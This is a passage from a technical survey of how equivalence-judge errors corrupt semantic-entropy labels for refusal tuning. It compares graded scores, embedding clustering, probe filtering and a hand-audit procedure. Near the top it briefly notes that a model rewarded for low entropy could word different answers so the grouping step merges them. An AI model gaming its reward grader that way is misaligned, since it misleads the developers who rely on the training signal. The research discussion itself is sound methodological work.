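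All three models trained on the same 302 refusals. Teaching a model to state things it doesn't know in its other answers eliminated nearly all of its refusals, and half as many unknown claims reduced refusals almost as much. A question wrongly labeled "known" has a similar effect, since its target states an answer on which the model's own samples disagreed. The comparison is loose because the unknown claims here came from human-written answers, while refusal tuning uses the model's own. The number of claims per answer also varied between the three models. Still, the result suggests that merge errors deserve more attention than their small number would imply.

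Merge errors matter for a different reason in training methods that use semantic entropy without refusals. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for lowering the entropy of its own answers to reasoning problems. It lists matching rules and a small language model as low-compute ways of grouping the answers. A model trained this way could lower its entropy by settling on one answer, or by wording different answers so that the grouping step merges them. Such wording is hard to achieve when the final answers are numbers, but it might not be with free text. An and Xu's confidence reward has the same weakness, though their extra reward for correct answers limits it.

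### Labels that perfect clusters would leave wrong

Even a perfect judge would label a question "known" if the model kept repeating the same false answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reviews earlier work that isolated such cases by sampling fifteen answers per question and keeping the wrong answers that all fifteen samples agreed on. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these, compared with 0.88 on wrong answers that varied across samples.

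An AUROC below 0.5 follows almost from the definition. These errors all have an entropy of zero, the lowest possible score, so right answers can only tie with them or score higher. Improving the judge cannot raise the AUROC above 0.5 in this case, and a more accurate judge may lower the entropy of a repeated falsehood that a poor judge had wrongly split into several groups.

Associated errors are probably the most likely to repeat in this way. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly and made 1,406 associated errors (16% of all errors) and 7,381 unassociated ones. Associated errors were more common for popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among the least popular, the shares were 5%, 1% and 94%.

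For example, Obama's name often appears alongside Chicago in the training text, which helps the model complete a sentence about where he studied but misleads it about where he was born. The output distribution is concentrated in both cases, so the model would probably give the same answer each time it is sampled. If agreement between samples sorted answers as the blocking test does, counting both correct answers and associated errors as "known", 29% of the "known" questions would have a false training target. This figure is rough because the line between the two kinds of error depends on Cheang and colleagues' cut-off.

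Reading the model's internal activations may not solve the problem. On associated errors, a probe (a small classifier that reads these activations) separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69 for LLaMA, and the probability of the answer's words did no better than chance, at 0.49. Both methods scored 0.86 or more on unassociated errors.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports more hopeful results. On TruthfulQA, the set of common misconceptions where semantic entropy reached only 0.58, probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97 across eleven models. However, the probes were tested on prewritten right and wrong answers to the same question, and the model might never have given many of the wrong ones. Cheang and colleagues tested the model's own mistakes, which is closer to what refusal tuning needs. The probes were also trained on correctness labels, and one trained on a single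 dataset reached an AUROC of only 0.39 to 0.66 on others. Using probes to correct the abstention labels would therefore require the reference answers that semantic entropy was supposed to make unnecessary.

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call mainstream uncertainty methods unsupervised clustering in disguise, because they measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. They also argue that the results depend heavily on hand-chosen settings and that researchers lack solid ground truth for evaluating the methods. All three objections apply to refusal tuning with clusters, where changing the threshold changes the labels and an 8-billion-parameter model graded the outcome. But calling it a category error goes too far. Most of LLaMA's errors in the data above were of the unassociated kind, and consistency is a good guide to errors that vary across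 samples, with an AUROC of 0.88.

Comparing different models' answers catches some of the rest. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh et al., 2026) studied five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten long-form tasks and found that disagreement between models flags wrong answers on which a single model's samples agree. This comparison would not help with a misconception that all the models share. The measure also depends on how similar in meaning the models' answers are, so it too needs an equivalence judge, and two models are likely to word the same fact more differently than one model does.

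## Ways to reduce the errors

The most direct fix is a stronger equivalence judge, which helped Tjandra and colleagues with full-sentence answers. Even a strong judge makes mistakes, so researchers have also tried to limit the effect of each mistake. Some replace the clusters with a smoother score, others change how the clusters form, and others filter or relabel the questions before tuning.

### Scores that keep graded similarity

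Clustering reduces every comparison between answers to a yes or a no. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists this loss of graded similarity as one of two limitations of standard semantic entropy. The other is that a small sample can miss some meanings. Two methods address the first limitation by keeping similarity graded.

In 2024, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy*, proposed the following procedure for $N$ sampled answers:

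1. An NLI classifier compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction adds 1 to the pair's weight $W_{ij}$ for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so the weight lies between 0 and 2.
2. The answers become the nodes of a network, with the weights as the strength of the links. From the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ holds the sum of each row of $W$ on its diagonal, the method computes the heat kernel $K = e^{-tL}$. Its entries describe how much heat would flow from one answer to another in a time $t$.
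3. Dividing each entry $K_{ij}$ by $N\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}$ makes the diagonal add up to 1.
4. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the result, which is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$KLE = -\mathrm{Tr}(K \ln K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

When all the answers are closely linked, one eigenvalue is near 1 and the entropy is near 0. When no two answers are linked, every eigenvalue is $1/N$ and the entropy is $\ln N$. If the classifier misses a match between two paraphrases, heat still flows between them through the answers that match both.

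Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, use a simpler score without a network:

$$SNNE = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the similarity of two answers and $\tau$ is a scaling constant, which they set to 1. An answer with many close neighbours has a large inner sum, which lowers the score. Both methods include semantic entropy as a special case. The pairwise score, for instance, equals semantic entropy if every pair in the same cluster contributes $1/N$ and every other pair contributes 0, because the inner sum is then the cluster's share of the answers.

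This table compares the scores for ten answers about the capital of Australia. The kernel column uses $t = 0.3$, picked for illustration, and treats a missed match as neutral in both directions. The pairwise column uses a similarity of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

| Ten answers and the judge's verdicts | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say Canberra, all pairs matched | 0 | 0.15 | −3.30 |
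| All say Canberra, one pair missed | 0 or 0.33 | 0.16 | −3.29 |
| All say Canberra, one answer matched with no other | 0.33 | 0.33 | −3.16 |
| Canberra in two wordings, five each, never matched | 0.69 | 0.61 | −2.92 |
| Five Canberra, five Sydney, judged contradictory | 0.69 | 1.37 | −2.92 |
| Ten contradictory answers | 2.30 | 2.30 | −2.46 |

If one missed pair involves the answer that opened the first cluster, it can create an extra cluster, which raises semantic entropy by 14% of its range. The same error changes the pairwise score by less than 2% of its range and the kernel score by less than 1%.

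Errors that affect a whole block of pairs are harder to tolerate than isolated ones. When the judge fails to match one answer with any of the other nine, the pairwise score moves by 17% of its range, slightly more than semantic entropy does. If the judge never matches two wordings of the same answer, the pairwise score is the same as for a model guessing between two cities. The kernel score is 0.61 for the two wordings and 1.37 for the two cities, because it gives a neutral verdict half credit. A threshold of 1 would therefore label both questions correctly, which no threshold on semantic entropy can do. This works only if the classifier returns "neutral" for paraphrases it misses and "contradiction" for real disagreements. The half credit also lowers the score from 2.30 to 1.30 when a model's ten answers are unrelated but not contradictory. Neither score corrects a merge error, because both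 give full similarity to a pair that the judge wrongly matches.

The choice of similarity measure can undo the benefit of grading. By default, Nguyen and colleagues measure word overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" score 0.29, while that sentence and the same sentence with Sydney score 0.83. Ten answers split evenly between the two Canberra wordings then get an uncertainty score of −3.01, and ten split evenly between the Canberra and Sydney sentences get −3.22. Lower means more certain, so a model that is guessing between cities appears more certain than one that knows the answer. Such cases were probably uncommon in their tests, because they asked for brief answers, which averaged four to five words for the two main models. They compared word overlap with entailment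 and embeddings only on summaries and translations.

### How well the graded scores rank questions

The heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations of model and dataset that Nikitin and colleagues tested. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.84, against 0.77 for semantic entropy. Weighting links by the classifier's plain verdicts worked better than weighting them by its probabilities, so the grading that helps comes from the half credit and the pattern of links.

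Nguyen and colleagues report that their score's AUROC, averaged over five question sets, was 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 0.79 and 0.80 for count-based semantic entropy. On the other four models, the gain was one or two points. It was largest on questions with many clusters, where semantic entropy no longer distinguishes between questions. However, their grading method may have inflated the results, because it counted an answer as correct only if its word overlap with the reference reached 50%. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" fails that test when the reference is "Canberra". A long correct answer also has little overlap with short ones in the sample, so the score could flag it as an error and be counted as right.

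Two later comparisons disagree about kernel language entropy. McCabe and colleagues ranked ten methods on sentence-length answers and placed it somewhere in the top three, with the pairwise score sixth. The method with the highest estimate was also graded. It feeds entailment probabilities into a network to estimate the number of meanings, which need not be a whole number. But in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, the heat kernel beat ordinary semantic entropy in only five of 20 combinations of model and dataset, although Nikitin and colleagues also used three of the four models and all five datasets.

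Refusal tuning would need a threshold to turn either score into a label, and the thresholds from 0.25 to 2.25 cannot be reused. With ten answers and similarities between 0 and 1, the pairwise score is always negative, so every question would be labeled "known". The kernel score is lowest when the answers agree perfectly, and that lowest value is 0.15 in the example above but changes with $t$. Nikitin and colleagues found that default kernel settings worked about as well as tuned ones, but choosing the threshold would take held-out questions with reference answers. Neither team tuned a model on labels made from its score.

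Graded scores do not help with repeated false answers, which *From Tokens to Semantics* still describes as hard to detect.

### Clustering by embeddings

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (called Emb-SE in its tables) still clusters the answers but drops the entailment check. An encoder turns each answer, together with its question, into a vector of length 1, and the method groups the vectors with K-medoids, which picks actual answers as cluster centres and assigns every other answer to the nearest one. The method tries each number of clusters from two to ten and rejects any grouping in which the average distance from a centre exceeds a compactness limit. Among the remaining groupings, it looks for the point where adding clusters stops improving the Davies–Bouldin index, a ratio of the spread inside clusters to the distance between them.

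The experiments covered TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open, BioASQ and the arithmetic problems of SVAMP, with four models of about 7 billion parameters. The method had the best or joint best AUROC among seven methods in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat entailment-based semantic entropy in 16. However, the average gain in AUROC was only 0.005, while the margin of error on each result is 0.02 to 0.04. The method also had an advantage, because its compactness limit and a second setting were tuned for each model and dataset, using correctness labels to maximize AUROC, and semantic entropy has no such settings. The evidence supports the paper's more modest claim, that embeddings can replace the classifier on short answers with little loss.

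The minimum of two clusters is a serious drawback for labelling. The method puts all ten answers in one cluster only if their vectors are practically identical, so any remaining difference in wording produces a second cluster even when the model is certain. Tjandra and colleagues compute the entropy for their labels from the number of answers in each cluster, and with that measure a threshold of 0.25 would label such a question "unknown". The paper instead weights clusters by the probability of their texts, which reduces the effect of some of these splits because a long paraphrase usually has a low probability.

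The other weak point is answers that differ in one fact. The paper doesn't test these directly, but SVAMP comes close because its answers are numbers. On SVAMP, the method trailed semantic entropy by 0.004 to 0.014 for three of the four models and led by 0.001 for the fourth, all within the margin of error. A stronger reason for concern is that the general-purpose encoder gave Hoche and colleagues' contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91.

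If the encoder here behaves similarly, the compactness limit offers little protection. A similarity of 0.91 corresponds to a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.91} \approx 0.42$. One "Sydney" sentence in a cluster of ten would add only 0.04 to the average distance from the centre, while the tuned limits ranged from 0.10 to 0.25. The Davies–Bouldin index might still favour a separate cluster for that sentence.

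### Dropping doubtful questions

A question with an uncertain label can simply stay out of the training set. An and colleagues do this with a probe on the model's hidden states. They call the region where the states of known and unknown questions overlap the gray zone. Their method, GeoDe, has three steps:

1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions once each. An LLM judge checks every answer against the reference answer, which sorts the questions into "known" and "unknown". A logistic regression then learns to predict this label from the hidden state $x$ at the last token of the question, or in a second version at the last token of the answer.
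2. For each remaining question, the method computes the distance from the probe's boundary, $|w^\top x + b| / \lVert w \rVert$, where $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset that the probe learned. It keeps the quarter of the questions farthest away.
3. The side of the boundary determines the new label. Questions on the "known" side keep their reference answer as the target, and the others get "I don't know".

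The first labels are therefore based on correctness, and the method needs reference answers throughout. It does not use sampled answers or clusters, so split and merge errors cannot affect the labels. The label errors come from lucky guesses and grading mistakes instead.

An and colleagues give each tuned model a reliability score out of 100, which combines how well it answers questions the original model got right with how well it refuses questions the original got wrong. On TriviaQA, GeoDe scored 77.1 with Llama3-8B, compared with 74.4 for R-Tuning, and 77.6 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 75.0. On Natural Questions, which the models had not trained on, GeoDe's gains over R-Tuning were 5.3 points for Llama3-8B and 2.9 for Qwen3-8B.

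| Training questions | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning, random selection | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| Only questions answered right ten times out of ten, or wrong ten times out of ten | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Farthest quarter, question state | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Farthest quarter, answer state | 75.6 | 60.0 |
| Middle quarter, question state | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter, question state | 73.2 | 58.0 |

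The second row is the closest existing test of dropping questions by the consistency of sampled answers, and this filter achieved nearly half of GeoDe's gain. An and colleagues' claim that the filter is inferior to their method holds only for the version that uses the question state. The answer-state version did worse than the filter on TriviaQA and no better on Natural Questions.

Dropping too many questions lowers the score. Keeping a quarter of them left about 19,400 for training. Keeping only 6.25%, or about 4,900, reduced the TriviaQA score to 68.1, well below R-Tuning. Tjandra and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions, so someone working at that scale would do better to label more questions before discarding any.

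### What a gap in the entropy would remove

The same idea carries over to semantic entropy by using two thresholds. Suppose the labelling drops every question with an entropy between 0.25 and 0.75, labels those below "known" and those above "unknown". With ten answers, six combinations of cluster sizes fall in the gap:

| Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Possible split error | Possible real disagreement |
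|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 0.325 | one stray paraphrase | one answer in ten differs |
| 8, 2 | 0.500 | two strays, matched with each other | two in ten differ |
| 7, 3 | 0.611 | a less common wording | three in ten differ |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.639 | two separate strays | two different wrong answers |
| 6, 4 | 0.673 | two wordings | nearly even guess |
| 5, 5 | 0.693 | two wordings | even guess between two answers |

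The gain is large for scattered split errors. With the invented 5% chance of each answer being left out, 63% of perfectly consistent questions keep all ten answers together and stay "known", while 36% have one or two answers left out and are dropped. Only 0.8% have three or more left out and get the wrong label. Of the consistent questions that remain, about 1.3% are wrongly labeled, compared with 37% under a single threshold of 0.25.

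The gap also removes questions whose sampled answers use two wordings that the judge never matches. The tuned model then learns neither to refuse these questions nor to answer them. Questions with three unmatched wordings would still get the label "unknown".

But the gap between the two thresholds also discards questions on which the model really is split evenly, such as one with five answers of Canberra and five of Sydney. These are useful examples for teaching the model to say "I don't know", because it readily produces a plausible wrong answer to them. The gap also removes them only if the judge groups the answers correctly. Suppose the training set has 100 such questions and the judge wrongly merges the two cities on eight of them. With a single threshold of 0.50, 92 get the correct label "unknown" and eight get the label "known". The gap removes the 92 but keeps the eight, so every remaining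 question of this kind trains the model to state a guess.

Filtering can also change the balance of the training set. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the proportion of "known" ones. As that proportion rose, both correct and false answers became more frequent. A gap that removes more "unknown" questions than "known" ones would therefore make the tuned model answer more often, even if every remaining label were right. Resampling to restore the original balance would avoid this.

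### Probes trained on semantic entropy

A probe can also learn from semantic entropy, with no reference answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) computes semantic entropy for a set of training questions, labels each as high or low, and trains a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden states of a single answer. At test time, the probe needs only one answer, or even just the question, so there is no need to sample ten answers every time a user asks something.

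They chose the dividing line from the entropies alone. It is the value $\gamma$ that makes the two groups as uniform as possible, measured by the squared distances of the entropies from their group's average:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \sum_{j\,:\,H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{low})^2 + \sum_{j\,:\,H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{high})^2$$

This alternative to the threshold search of Tjandra and colleagues requires no reference answers. If a poor judge raised every entropy by the same amount, the dividing line would rise too. But the method doesn't consider which questions the model gets right.

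The entropies came from a DeBERTa classifier for short answers and from GPT-3.5 for sentences. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes carried over to new kinds of question better than probes trained on correctness, but did not match semantic entropy computed from samples. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) is less favourable to entropy probes. Averaged over models, sampled semantic entropy scored 0.760 on BioASQ (higher is better), compared with 0.723 for the entropy probe and 0.721 for a correctness probe. On a second medical set, the entropy probe scored lowest at 0.610, compared with 0.702 for sampled semantic entropy and 0.659 for the correctness probe.

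For refusal tuning, the more interesting use of a probe would be to clean the labels. A probe trained on thousands of noisy labels has to rely on what the "unknown" questions have in common, so its prediction might differ from a label that does not fit the pattern. But the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 dimensions, so a logistic regression trained on 2,000 questions can usually fit every label, including the wrong ones. Dividing the questions into, say, five parts and relabeling each part with a probe trained on the other four avoids this problem.

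A probe of this kind would effectively give each question the majority label of similar questions, so it can correct an error only if most similar questions are labeled correctly. With a threshold of 0.25, most consistent questions would be labeled correctly at the hypothetical 5% error rate. At 10%, most would be mislabeled, and the probe would learn to label consistent questions "unknown".

| Source of the wrong label | What a probe would probably do | Why |
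|---|---|---|
| A stray paraphrase on a few questions of every kind | smooth it out | similar questions have the right label |
| Two unrelated names merged by a small classifier | smooth it out | the merge depends on the particular names |
| Chance in the ten samples, near the threshold | smooth it out | the next question like it may fall on the other side |
| A date format that the judge never matches | learn it | most date questions have the same wrong label |
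| Long and short wordings that never match | learn it | the mistake recurs wherever both wordings are natural |
| The same false answer in all ten samples | learn it, as "known" | the entropy is correctly zero |

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on labels with known grouping errors. A probe that reads the end of an answer may also be more likely to pick up wording errors than one that reads only the question, because the hidden state at the end of an answer reflects the answer's form.

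In a related test, An and colleagues used a probe trained on correctness to relabel the questions before tuning, without dropping any. With the question state, this did better than R-Tuning in four of eight comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. Relabelling alone therefore seems less dependable than relabelling and also dropping the questions near the boundary.

Requiring two judges to agree that answers match reduces merge errors but increases splits. *SEReDeEP* (2025) trains entropy probes on verdicts from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counts two answers as equivalent only if both models find entailment in both directions. If each model independently missed 5% of true matches and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones, the pair would miss 9.75% and accept 0.04%. Requiring agreement is therefore the wrong choice at a low threshold, where splits cause most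 of the mislabeling.

### A hand audit of the clusters

The right repair depends on which errors the training set contains, and a few hundred comparisons by hand are enough for a first estimate of them. These comparisons require the sampled answers, the judge's clusters and the labels saved from the labelling run.

Before reading any questions or answers, the rater should write down rules for doubtful cases, such as whether "Texas" matches "Dallas, Texas", how close two figures must be to match, and whether a missing list item matters. The rater then sees the question and the answers in random order, without the judge's verdicts.

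The first stage estimates split and merge rates. A random sample of all pairs would mostly contain identical texts, which tell the rater nothing, so the audit covers only pairs from the same question whose cleaned texts differ. It then samples separately from the pairs that the judge put in one cluster and those it kept apart. Suppose there are $J$ joined pairs, of which a share $m$ turn out to differ in meaning, and $A$ separated pairs, of which a share $s$ turn out to mean the same. Then

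$$\text{split rate} = \frac{A s}{A s + J(1-m)} \qquad\qquad \text{merge rate} = \frac{J m}{J m + A(1-s)}$$

The split rate is the share of equivalent pairs that the judge separated, and the merge rate is the share of different pairs that it joined. Suppose a judge joined 20,000 pairs and separated 30,000, and the rater reads 200 of each. Ten of the joined pairs are wrong (5%), and 36 of the separated pairs should have been joined (18%). Scaled to all pairs, the split rate is 5,400 out of 24,400, or 22%, and the merge rate is 1,000 out of 25,600, or 4%. Reading only joined pairs, as in the audit reported in *Anchor and Check*, would have revealed the wrongly joined pairs but missed the larger number of wrongly separated ones.

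Pair rates do not convert directly into a flip rate because errors come in blocks, so the second stage uses whole questions:

1. Draw 100 questions at random from those labeled "known" and 100 from those labeled "unknown".
2. Sort the ten answers to each question into groups by hand. If the ten cleaned texts are identical, there is nothing to sort.
3. Compute the semantic entropy of the hand-made groups and apply the same threshold.
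4. Count the labels that change, and scale each count up to the size of its group.

With invented results for a training set of 2,000 questions, the calculation looks like this.

| Label from the judge | Questions in the training set | Read by hand | Label changed | Estimated flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| known | 1,200 | 100 | 3 | 36 |
| unknown | 800 | 100 | 18 | 144 |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 | 21 | 180 |

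The flip rate is 9%, with a margin of error of about four points. The two kinds of flip should stay separate because they cause different problems. Here, 1,308 questions should have been labeled "known", and tuning would teach the model to refuse 144 of them (11%). Of the 1,200 questions labeled "known", 3% would have a guess as their training target.

The rater should then sort the changed labels by kind of question. If 12 of the 18 wrong "unknown" labels are on date questions, which make up a fifth of the set, a rule for comparing dates will help more than a different threshold, and a probe would probably learn the same mistake. If the 18 are spread over all kinds of question, a gap in the entropy or a probe is more likely to help.

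Researchers can reuse the hand-made groups to measure the flip rate at every threshold, and for any other judge run on the same answers, without reading the answers again. They should use half of the 200 questions to choose the judge and threshold and the other half to measure the flip rate, because measuring it on the questions used for the choice would tend to make it look too low.

Running a second LLM judge over the whole training set is a cheap way to find additional doubtful questions, those where the two judges lead to different labels. It can't replace the random sample, because both models may make the same mistake. An and colleagues measured how well two small models agreed when grading answers against references. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. They traced the lowest value to science questions with several valid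 answers.

The model that grades the final answers also needs checking, because its grades determine the threshold. Nikitin and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Tjandra and colleagues also used for grading, with human raters on 100 answers and found 90% agreement.

Finally, a second person should independently regroup about 50 of the questions. If the two people's groups lead to different labels about as often as the judge's labels differ from the first person's, the audit can't distinguish the judge's errors from ordinary disagreement between people, and the written rules should be improved before the judge.
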